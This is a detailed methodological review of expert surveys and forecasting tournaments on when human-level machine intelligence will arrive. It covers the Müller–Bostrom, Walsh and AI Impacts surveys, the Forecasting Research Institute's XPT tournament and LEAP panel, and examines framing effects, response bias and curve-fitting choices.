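They chose their definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, partly for tactical reasons. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps, and "human-level intelligence" tended to provoke resistance. They later regretted not explaining "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in. One expert objected that he or she couldn't say what a typical human was.

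Respondents first ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI, a question meant to make them consider what HLMI involves. They then chose the years when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000 and included "never". Finally, assuming HLMI existed, they estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty. The table gives the median answers.

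| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
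| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom summarize these results as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, with superintelligence following in less than thirty years.

The overall 50% year is the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, and many people probably chose the round number 2040. The average of the four medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047, so the AGI group made the overall date only a few years earlier.

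The groups differed more in their forecasts of superintelligence. The median estimate among people from the AGI conferences was a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. "Less than 30 years" is a reasonable summary of the combined sample but a poor one of the most cited authors' views. The AGI group also gave, on average, a 24% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad long-run effects on humanity, compared with 8% among the most cited authors.

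Individual forecasts varied much more than the medians. Across all the groups, the mean 50% year was 2081, 41 years after the median, because some people chose dates centuries away but nobody could choose a date before 2012. Twenty-eight respondents said that the probability would never reach 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they left them out of the medians too, 2075 is the median for the 142 people who gave a year. The median for all 170 would be later, about 60% of the way through the 142 years, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway.

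The groups are also small. If the 29 most cited authors who replied were a random sample from a much larger profession, a 95% confidence interval for the profession's median would run from the ninth earliest of their answers to the ninth latest. A difference of two years between this group and another is therefore very little evidence of a real difference in opinion.

The respondents weren't a random sample. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, had given a keynote speech at the first group's conference but refused to fill in the questionnaire, which he called biased and "a waste of time". If many people who thought like him also refused, the published dates would be too early.

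Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressing them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one person from the philosophy conference gave a 50% year 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that the answers didn't support the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, though they acknowledged that the sample was very small. Because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, the check is little evidence against that worry. People who answer after a personal request may also be more like the original respondents than like Dreyfus.

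They didn't check the AGI group in this way, partly because that group already seemed biased in the opposite direction. Their general reply to such criticism is that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than obtain well-founded predictions.

### Etzioni's poll and the dispute over comparison

In March 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tested whether Müller and Bostrom's dates depended on whom they had asked. He wrote to 193 leading researchers, all Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's demanding definition, and offered four answers. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. In the title of his article in *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni said that experts don't consider superintelligent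 AI a threat to humanity.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh finds it very difficult to draw conclusions from the comparison. Etzioni asked about superintelligence rather than HLMI, gave no probability and offered only four possible answers. Walsh notes that the two sets of results look similar if "when will we achieve it" means "when will it be 90% likely".

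The Fellows' answers also don't contradict the dates in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. The most cited authors in that survey put the 50% year for HLMI at 2050 and gave an even chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. Someone with these views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, because 25 years from 2016 was 2041. So would someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 or in 2900. The clearest difference is that a quarter of the Fellows chose "never", while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought HLMI would never become 50% likely. Some of this difference probably comes from Etzioni's stricter definition.

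### Experts and newspaper readers in 2017

Walsh also ran a larger survey in January and February 2017. He suspected that researchers outside the AGI community would give later dates, and asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. For comparison, he recruited 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website that publishes articles by academics. He kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI.

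| Group | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts expected even odds of HLMI more than two decades before either group of experts. Their 50% year was almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall result of 2040, and Walsh observes that respondents to that earlier survey were closer to his non-experts than to either expert group.

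The AGI group's optimism can't fully explain why Müller and Bostrom's survey gave much earlier dates than Walsh's experts did. The most cited authors in that survey were also leading AI researchers, but their 50% year was 2050, 11 years before that of Walsh's AI experts, and their 90% year was 39 years earlier. The gap is harder to explain because Walsh had expected recent advances such as deep learning to make the 2017 forecasts earlier than the 2013 ones.

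The questionnaires may explain some of it. Walsh's respondents first had to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. After considering so many jobs that machines couldn't yet do, they may have become more cautious about predicting a machine that could do most of them. Walsh also offered a short list of years that ended with "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolating between the listed dates. No specific date after 2100 was listed, so the figures 2109 and 2118 are less exact than they look.

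The comparison with the public also has a selection problem. The non-experts found the survey through an article about job automation and a computer program that had beaten some of the world's best poker players. Those who read it and chose to respond were probably more interested in AI than most people. They were also unusually well educated, as 85% of the site's readers had a degree. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared, but his poll can't show what the public as a whole expected.

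### A test of self-selection

The AGI group's early dates may reflect who attends AGI conferences. People who expect human-level AI within twenty years have a good reason to go, while those who consider the idea confused will probably stay away. The group's members may also have thought harder about general intelligence than people who work on narrower problems, in which case their forecasts could be better. Müller and Bostrom's results are compatible with both explanations.

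Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee measured the difference better in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly selected people at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. Random selection kept enthusiasts from volunteering for the sample, but the people invited could still choose not to answer.

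The survey avoided "AGI" and similar terms. It asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For the two higher percentages, respondents gave separate dates for a collection of specialised systems and for a single "broadly capable" one. The median times until a 50% chance were:

- 10 years for half of all tasks
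- 25 years for 90% of tasks with specialised systems, and 32.5 years with one broad system
- 50 years for 99% of tasks, with either kind

The same people answered all these questions, so differences in the sample can't explain why the dates vary. Raising the share of tasks from 50% to 99% moved the median from 2028 to 2068. This forty-year difference came only from changing the definition, and it is larger than any difference between the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey or Walsh's at the 50% probability level.

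To isolate the effect of the conference, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They held occupation, region and gender constant and compared the logarithms of people's forecasts. For a single system that could do 99% of tasks, attending the Prague conference had a coefficient of −0.774. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical Prague attendee's waiting time was

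*e*^(−0.774) ≈ 0.46

times that of a similar person in Stockholm. Where the Stockholm attendee expected to wait 50 years for even odds, the Prague attendee expected to wait about 23. The gap between the 10% and 90% years was also about half as wide, so the Prague attendees were more confident as well as more optimistic. The effect was weaker for systems that could do only half of all tasks, where it just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

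This is good evidence that the dates forecast in a poll depend on the conference where it is held, but it doesn't show which conference had the better forecasters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues roughly tested forecasting quality by identifying the 41 experts who gave a probability of 0% or 100% for at least one milestone in the next few years. They considered such certainty a mistake unless the expert had inside information, but the results were inconclusive.

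Self-selection by conference also explains little of the disagreement. Conference, occupation, region and gender together accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the 50% forecasts for the broad system that could do 99% of tasks.

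## Large surveys of machine learning researchers

Most of the small polls reached people through one or two conferences, so the forecast dates depended on who attended. Katja Grace and her colleagues tried to reduce this problem by writing to every author they could find who had published at the leading venues for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Baobao Zhang, who worked on the first survey, led a similar one in 2019.

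| Field date | People invited | Responses | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2015 authors at two conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 (Zhang) | 2018 authors at the same two conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | 2060, with a weaker definition | – |
| June–August 2022 | Recent authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
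| October 2023 | Recent authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | 2042 | 2098 |

The AI Impacts surveys all use the strict "every task" definition of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, defines human-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines should pass this lower threshold sooner, but the date forecast in 2019 is nearly the same as the one forecast in 2016, so the 2019 respondents may have been slightly less optimistic than the 2016 respondents.

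Some of the dates differ by a year or two between publications. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a preliminary summary, gives 2059 for HLMI, and the later journal article gives 2060. For the 2016 survey, the first paper puts FAOL 122 years away, which is 2138, and the journal article gives 2136.

The fourth survey appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' website describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the 2023 survey had more respondents. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio gives the dates and response figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team discarded more than a fifth of the responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before publication, so the 2042 forecast reflects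 what researchers expected then.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. Because eight years had also passed, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came after 2022.

### From three answers to one curve

The researchers randomly assign most respondents to answer questions about tasks (HLMI) and a smaller group to answer questions about occupations (FAOL). In 2023, the HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774. Half of the respondents get fixed-year questions and half get fixed-probability questions, and each person keeps the same form throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

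Each respondent then gives three estimates. In 2023, some gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team can't average years with probabilities, so it first has to turn each person's three estimates into a complete probability curve.

For this it uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is

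*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*)*θ*ᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ *x*ᵏ⁻¹*e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points. If the respondent gave probability *pᵢ* for time *tᵢ*, the computer minimises

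Σ(*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²

Finally, the team averages the individual curves, and the published 50% year is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The fitted curves can misrepresent respondents, who never see them. Every gamma curve approaches 100%, so it can't describe someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive. It also has only two adjustable numbers, which isn't enough to match three arbitrary points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found some very poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error treats this as a small mistake because the two figures are only ten percentage points apart, but the curve reduced the respondent's 10% chance that the event would take longer to 0.02%.

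Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points exactly. This hardly changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve therefore isn't a good reason to reject the published dates, though it would matter to anyone studying individual respondents.

### An example with three respondents

Suppose three researchers answered in 2023 and their 50% years for HLMI were 2038, 2043 and 2123. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that *k* is 2 for all of them. The formula then becomes

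*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*)*e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

which reaches 50% when *t* is about 1.68 times *θ*. The first researcher's 50% year is 15 years away, so her *θ* is about 8.9. The other two have values of about 11.9 and 59.6. Putting these into the formula gives the following chances of HLMI.

| By | First researcher | Second researcher | Third researcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 31% | 21% | 1% | 18% |
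| 2043 | 65% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 2049 | 79% | 64% | 7% | 50% |
| 2073 | 98% | 92% | 21% | 70% |
| 2123 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The median of the three 50% years is 2043, but the averaged curve reaches only 40% in that year and doesn't reach 50% until 2049. The median depends only on one researcher having given an earlier year and another a later year, while the average also depends on how sure they are. The third researcher gives HLMI a 5% chance of arriving by 2043, which is much further below 50% than the first researcher's 65% is above it.

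The averaged curve can also reach 50% before the median year. If the three 50% years were 2028, 2073 and 2083, with the same shape of curve, the median would be 2073 but the averaged curve would reach 50% in 2054. The first researcher would be nearly certain of HLMI by then, so the other two would need to give it only about a 25% chance each.

The real surveys show a similar but smaller difference. In the 2016 survey, the averaged curve reached 50% in 2061, while Grace and colleagues report a median of 2057 when they compare their respondents with Toby Walsh's. They found it reassuring that 2057 was close to Walsh's 2061 and 2065, although Walsh had asked only about most human professions. His experts therefore expected a much easier milestone no sooner than Grace's expected the harder one.

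Averaging probabilities limits the influence of extreme answers. In the first example, moving the third researcher's 50% year from 2123 to 2523 would delay the averaged curve's 50% year only from 2049 to 2051, but it would move the average of the three 50% years from 2068 to 2201. The raw answers from 2023 included such extremes. A few people gave numbers so large that the average number of years until a 90% chance of FAOL was about a million, while the median was 100.

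Respondents also disagree more than the averaged curve suggests. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so an average of 40% or 50% in such a year represents very few respondents. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely the team has estimated that average. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. The band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign of growing agreement.

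### Asking for a year or a probability

In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2040 for people who got the fixed-probability questions and in 2057 for those who got the fixed-year questions. Combining the two groups gives the headline date of 2047.

The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same effect without any fitted curves. In the fixed-probability group, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the fixed-year group, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and the median first reached 50% in the question about 40 years. So the typical researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 or by 2063, depending on the form of the question.

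The team assigned the forms at random to large groups, so chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain a gap this large. The form of the question must have caused most of it. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, for milestones and occupations as well as for HLMI.

The surveys don't establish why, but one possible reason is that each form of the question gives people different numbers to react to. Someone with only a vague opinion who reads "50%" has to name some date, and 20 years is a convenient one. If the same person reads "20 years", a low probability is an easy way to express doubt. If so, many respondents don't have a precise date in mind beforehand and construct an answer from the numbers in the question.

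### Asking about tasks or occupations

The other framing effect is larger. The 50% date for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Respondents thought full automation of labour (FAOL) was unlikely within a few decades. In 2023, among those asked how likely it was within fixed numbers of years, the median chance of FAOL was 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The median chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years was 50%.

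In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called this the weirdest part of the results and asked whether researchers really expected AI to be better than people at everything and then go largely unused for several generations. His objection would be decisive against a single person who gave both dates, but the dates come from separate groups of respondents, so it's possible that none of them held both views. Also, neither question was about whether people would use the AI.

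In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date for full automation 104 years away, but the 50% date for automating the job of AI researcher 109 years away. These forecasts contradict each other because AI research is an occupation, so full automation can't come first. The five-year difference is small compared with the length of the forecasts, but it suggests that some people answered the question about full automation with a rough impression of the distant future and didn't check it against their other answers.

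Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the question sets that might explain part of the gap. Only the HLMI questions told respondents to rule out major disruption to science, so people answering about occupations could allow for it and give later dates. Before the question about full automation, those people also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining how hard that job would be to automate may have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

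The occupation dates may be better because respondents thought about them harder, but thinking about the hardest job may also have made respondents forget that a machine capable of every other job, including AI research, could speed up work on the last one. No experiment in the series separates these possibilities. To do so, the team would have to ask some people about tasks after the same list of jobs, and others about occupations without the list.

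A third method in the surveys estimates a date without asking respondents for one. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time. At the same speed, the other two thirds would take 20 years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL.

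This gives some support to the earlier date, but less than it seems to, because each projection is for one area and HLMI needs all of them. The slowest areas therefore matter more than the median one. However, the calculation assumes constant speed, while 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

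### What the framing effects do to the forecasts

Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of their results. If apparently minor changes in wording move the answer by decades, even the average answer to any one question isn't a reliable guide. They add that respondents disagree so much that most of them must be far from the truth.

They defend the forecasts by arguing that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor, and that people who build AI systems are well placed to make informed guesses. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to hurry or regulate a technology is already relying on a forecast, usually an unstated one. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for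 closer study.

The argument about averages only partly succeeds. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, as when one person is 20 years too early and another is 20 years too late, but not errors that everyone shares, such as the framing effects. Doubling the sample would make the 2040 and 2057 dates more precise without bringing them closer together. Using both forms of the question prevents the team from reporting only the more striking date, but the midpoint is no more likely to be right unless the two forms err in opposite directions by similar amounts.

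Grace's point that guesses are unavoidable is stronger, but it justifies reading the surveys rather than relying on a particular year. Adamczewski usefully recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, and reporting two points on the curve. His methods give a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The chance reaches 50% in 2073, a year he would prefer people not to quote alone. The middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048.

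He also checked 20 articles that had cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. One of these gave both dates, and six gave only the HLMI date and left out the later FAOL date, even though the original paper had given the two equal prominence. A combined date would make this kind of selection harder.

The combined date of 2073 is a reasonable compromise if the two questions describe the same event. But if respondents took FAOL to include social and economic obstacles, 2073 mixes a forecast about engineering with one about society and is not a good answer to either question. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the answers is an improvement. For most purposes it's safer to give both dates and say that the respondents were chosen at random from the same pool.

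### Whether researchers changed their minds

Framing effects matter less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. If a question's form makes the forecast dates too early, the error should be similar each year.

The change between 2022 and 2023 is the best supported. Using only the answers to fixed-probability questions, the team found that the shifts from 2060 to 2047 for HLMI (*p* = 0.0001) and from 2164 to 2116 for FAOL (*p* = 0.0052) were much too large to be likely by chance. Even the fixed-year questions, which produce later forecasts, gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The team added four publication venues in 2023, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to those of the rest.

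ChatGPT came out between these surveys, and it may have persuaded researchers that progress was faster than they had thought. But their expectations for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both questionnaires, 21 had earlier expected dates in the second survey and 11 had later ones, and the average move was one year. Most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates couldn't have moved by 13 years, but a task expected in ten years would have moved by two or three if its wait had shrunk in the same proportion as the wait for HLMI.

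Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks in the comparison, but an earlier date for HLMI. They may have believed that general systems could reach HLMI without mastering each narrow skill first. They may also have answered the HLMI question out of general excitement. A later part of this report compares the task dates with what machines can now do, but that comparison can't show directly which explanation is right.

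Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date barely moved. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in fourteen months. A forecast that swings this much is poorly suited to detecting modest changes of opinion.

All these comparisons are between different samples. Zhang and colleagues tested for change more directly in 2019 by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. The group's 50% date moved from 2062, then 46 years away, to 2076, then 57 years away. The change wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the group had come to expect a later date. But it doesn't support the idea that individual researchers were moving their dates earlier in the late 2010s. No similar panel covers 2022 to 2024, when the large changes happened.

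### Who answers, and where they studied

Between 79% and 90% of the people invited to these surveys didn't answer. These non-respondents are the majority and could in principle all hold the same unusual view, so the answers alone can't show what most of the profession thinks. Relying on the surveys therefore requires evidence that non-respondents are similar to respondents.

In 2016, the team compared public information about roughly 400 respondents and 400 non-respondents and found little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. The invitation hadn't mentioned the survey's topic, so people who cared about the future of AI had no special reason to open the survey. The 2023 invitation said only that the topic was the future of AI progress. The team offered payment, usually about $50, and sent reminders, which should have brought in people who would otherwise have ignored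 the survey.

According to the *FAQ*, few people in the 2023 sample had an intense interest in the subject. 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about, or were particularly interested in, the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive. About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

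The checks leave some gaps, since groups that match on citations and gender may still differ in their opinions. In AI Impacts' most persuasive test, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is good evidence that the risk results didn't come from an excess of worried researchers, but it doesn't test the forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues raise a separate concern that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do.

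Response rates also fell from 21% to 10% over the series. The *FAQ* argues from an older comparison of 199 online surveys that 10% is normal for surveys sent to about 20,000 people. The lower rate still leaves more room for bias in the latest survey's date than in the first survey's. The *FAQ* compares the 2023 survey with a larger one by O'Donovan and colleagues, whose response rate was 4%.

Forecasts differed more by where respondents had studied than by any of these factors. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). More senior and more cited researchers didn't give noticeably different dates from the rest.

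The two groups agreed much more closely about the near future. Both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years. The Asian group gave 31 years for surgeons, and the North American group gave 41. So the wider gap can't come simply from one group's habit of giving lower numbers. Grace and colleagues offered no explanation for it. They used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. Many of the Asian group had since moved elsewhere, which makes local working conditions a less likely cause.

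The same regional difference appeared in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and correcting for this would make the overall HLMI date somewhat earlier. If a growing share of authors at these conferences had studied in Asia, the average date would also move earlier from one survey to the next, even if nobody changed their mind. This might account for some of the change since 2016, but the mix of authors can't have changed enough in fourteen months to explain the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023.

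Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably also underrepresented, because these companies have published less and less at the six venues. Portfolio attributes this caveat to the team behind the 2024 survey. These researchers have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also have commercial reasons to believe in fast progress. Including more of them might make the forecast dates earlier but no more accurate.

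### What would follow HLMI

Respondents also supposed that HLMI existed and estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after HLMI. The comparison covered all tasks in 2016 and all professions in the later reports. The median estimate for two years was 10% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For thirty years, it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys.

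Müller and Bostrom's respondents had been more confident about the thirty-year period, with a median of 75%, even though machines that met their weaker definition of HLMI would still have more to improve. This difference is another sign that their sample included many enthusiasts.

Respondents also estimated the chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster after HLMI. The median estimate in all three surveys was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. These figures are higher than the ones for vastly superior machines, but the two sets of estimates are consistent, since a very large number of machines only slightly better than human scientists could speed up research a great deal.

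The third question described an argument for an "intelligence explosion": if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct.

This answer is hard to reconcile with the 20% chance of dramatically faster progress within two years. The longer period and the form of the question may each explain some of the difference. A respondent can find an argument "broadly correct" without accepting its schedule, and people who read a plausible chain of reasoning may give its conclusion a higher probability. In 2016, the middle half of answers to the two-year question about technology ranged from 5% to 50%, so the median summarizes very different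 opinions. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a serious possibility.

Combining these answers with the HLMI dates gives a rough minimum probability for vastly superior machines. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance that vastly superior machines follow within thirty years, the chance of such machines by 2077 is at least 30%. The calculation assumes that the second probability is the same whether HLMI comes early or late, and any weaknesses in the 2047 date also affect the result. If the calculation starts from the FAOL date instead, the 30% minimum doesn't apply until 2146.

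## Standing panels and forecasting tournaments

Researchers who answer an AI Impacts survey are paid the same however accurate their forecasts are, and most of them never answer a second time. Forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to improve on both points. The organisers publish a rule for deciding each question, pay for accuracy where they can, and recruit superforecasters as well as specialists. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, so they have a measured record that AI researchers generally lack. A standing panel also questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

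The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has run the main examples of both designs.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lasted four months in 2022 and covered threats to humanity, including AI. It had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

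Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made. The organisers designed the rewards to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share decisive facts, which they would do best to keep to themselves in an ordinary tournament.

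One question on AGI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. This replaces a disputed definition with one person's judgment, although Bostrom was born in 1973, so nobody can have taken the version about 2100 quite literally. Another question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests:

- a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out
- questions from many fields of expertise
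- programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learning the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

The table gives the median answers when forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Answers | Advanced AI, median year (90% range) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
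| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27–32 | 2060 (2035–2120) | 32–34 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12–15 | 2046 (2029–2097) | 23–24 |
| Experts in the field | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9 |

The tournament had 169 participants, but far fewer answered its AGI questions. With five answers, the median is just one person's forecast. The gap between superforecasters and experts is more informative because it is in the same direction on both questions. Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's subjects, and most of all on AI.

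The institute also made an indirect estimate. Ajeya Cotra had built a model of when developers could afford enough computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. With some of the superforecasters' answers as inputs, the model gave a chance of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. These figures are close to the superforecasters' direct answers about Bostrom, but they don't reflect the superforecasters' views alone, because the calculation kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computing is needed.

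A follow-up survey, with no rewards or teams, produced lower numbers. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Superforecasters who took part in both had put the chance of Bostrom's affirmation by 2050 at 21%. The stricter economic definition probably explains much of the drop. The sample also changed: 78 superforecasters answered the survey question, but only about 30 of them had answered the one about Bostrom.

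### How the standing panel chooses its experts

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to survey it every month for at least three years. The working paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

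The researchers wanted to recruit people a government would be likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists and economists, contributors to leading AI models, staff at policy institutes, and honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Invited experts could recommend others, and the researchers asked them to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a sensible precaution against cliques, which Gordon warned about in Delphi panels and which are a risk in any method based on recommendation.

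Of the 4,013 people on the lists for the four fields, 280 (7%) completed a survey. That is a lower response rate than in any AI Impacts survey, which is unsurprising because LEAP involves a monthly commitment. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents.

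Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers because some groups were more likely to respond than others. If a group is twice as common among respondents as among invitees, each member's answer counts about half as much. The weights hardly changed the results, which suggests that the mix of company staff and people affiliated with effective altruism didn't skew them much. Weights can't correct for an opinion that made people refuse to take part if that opinion is unrelated to their age, employer or affiliations.

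Experts receive 2,000 dollars for a full year, or about 167 dollars a survey, and superforecasters receive half as much. There are extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

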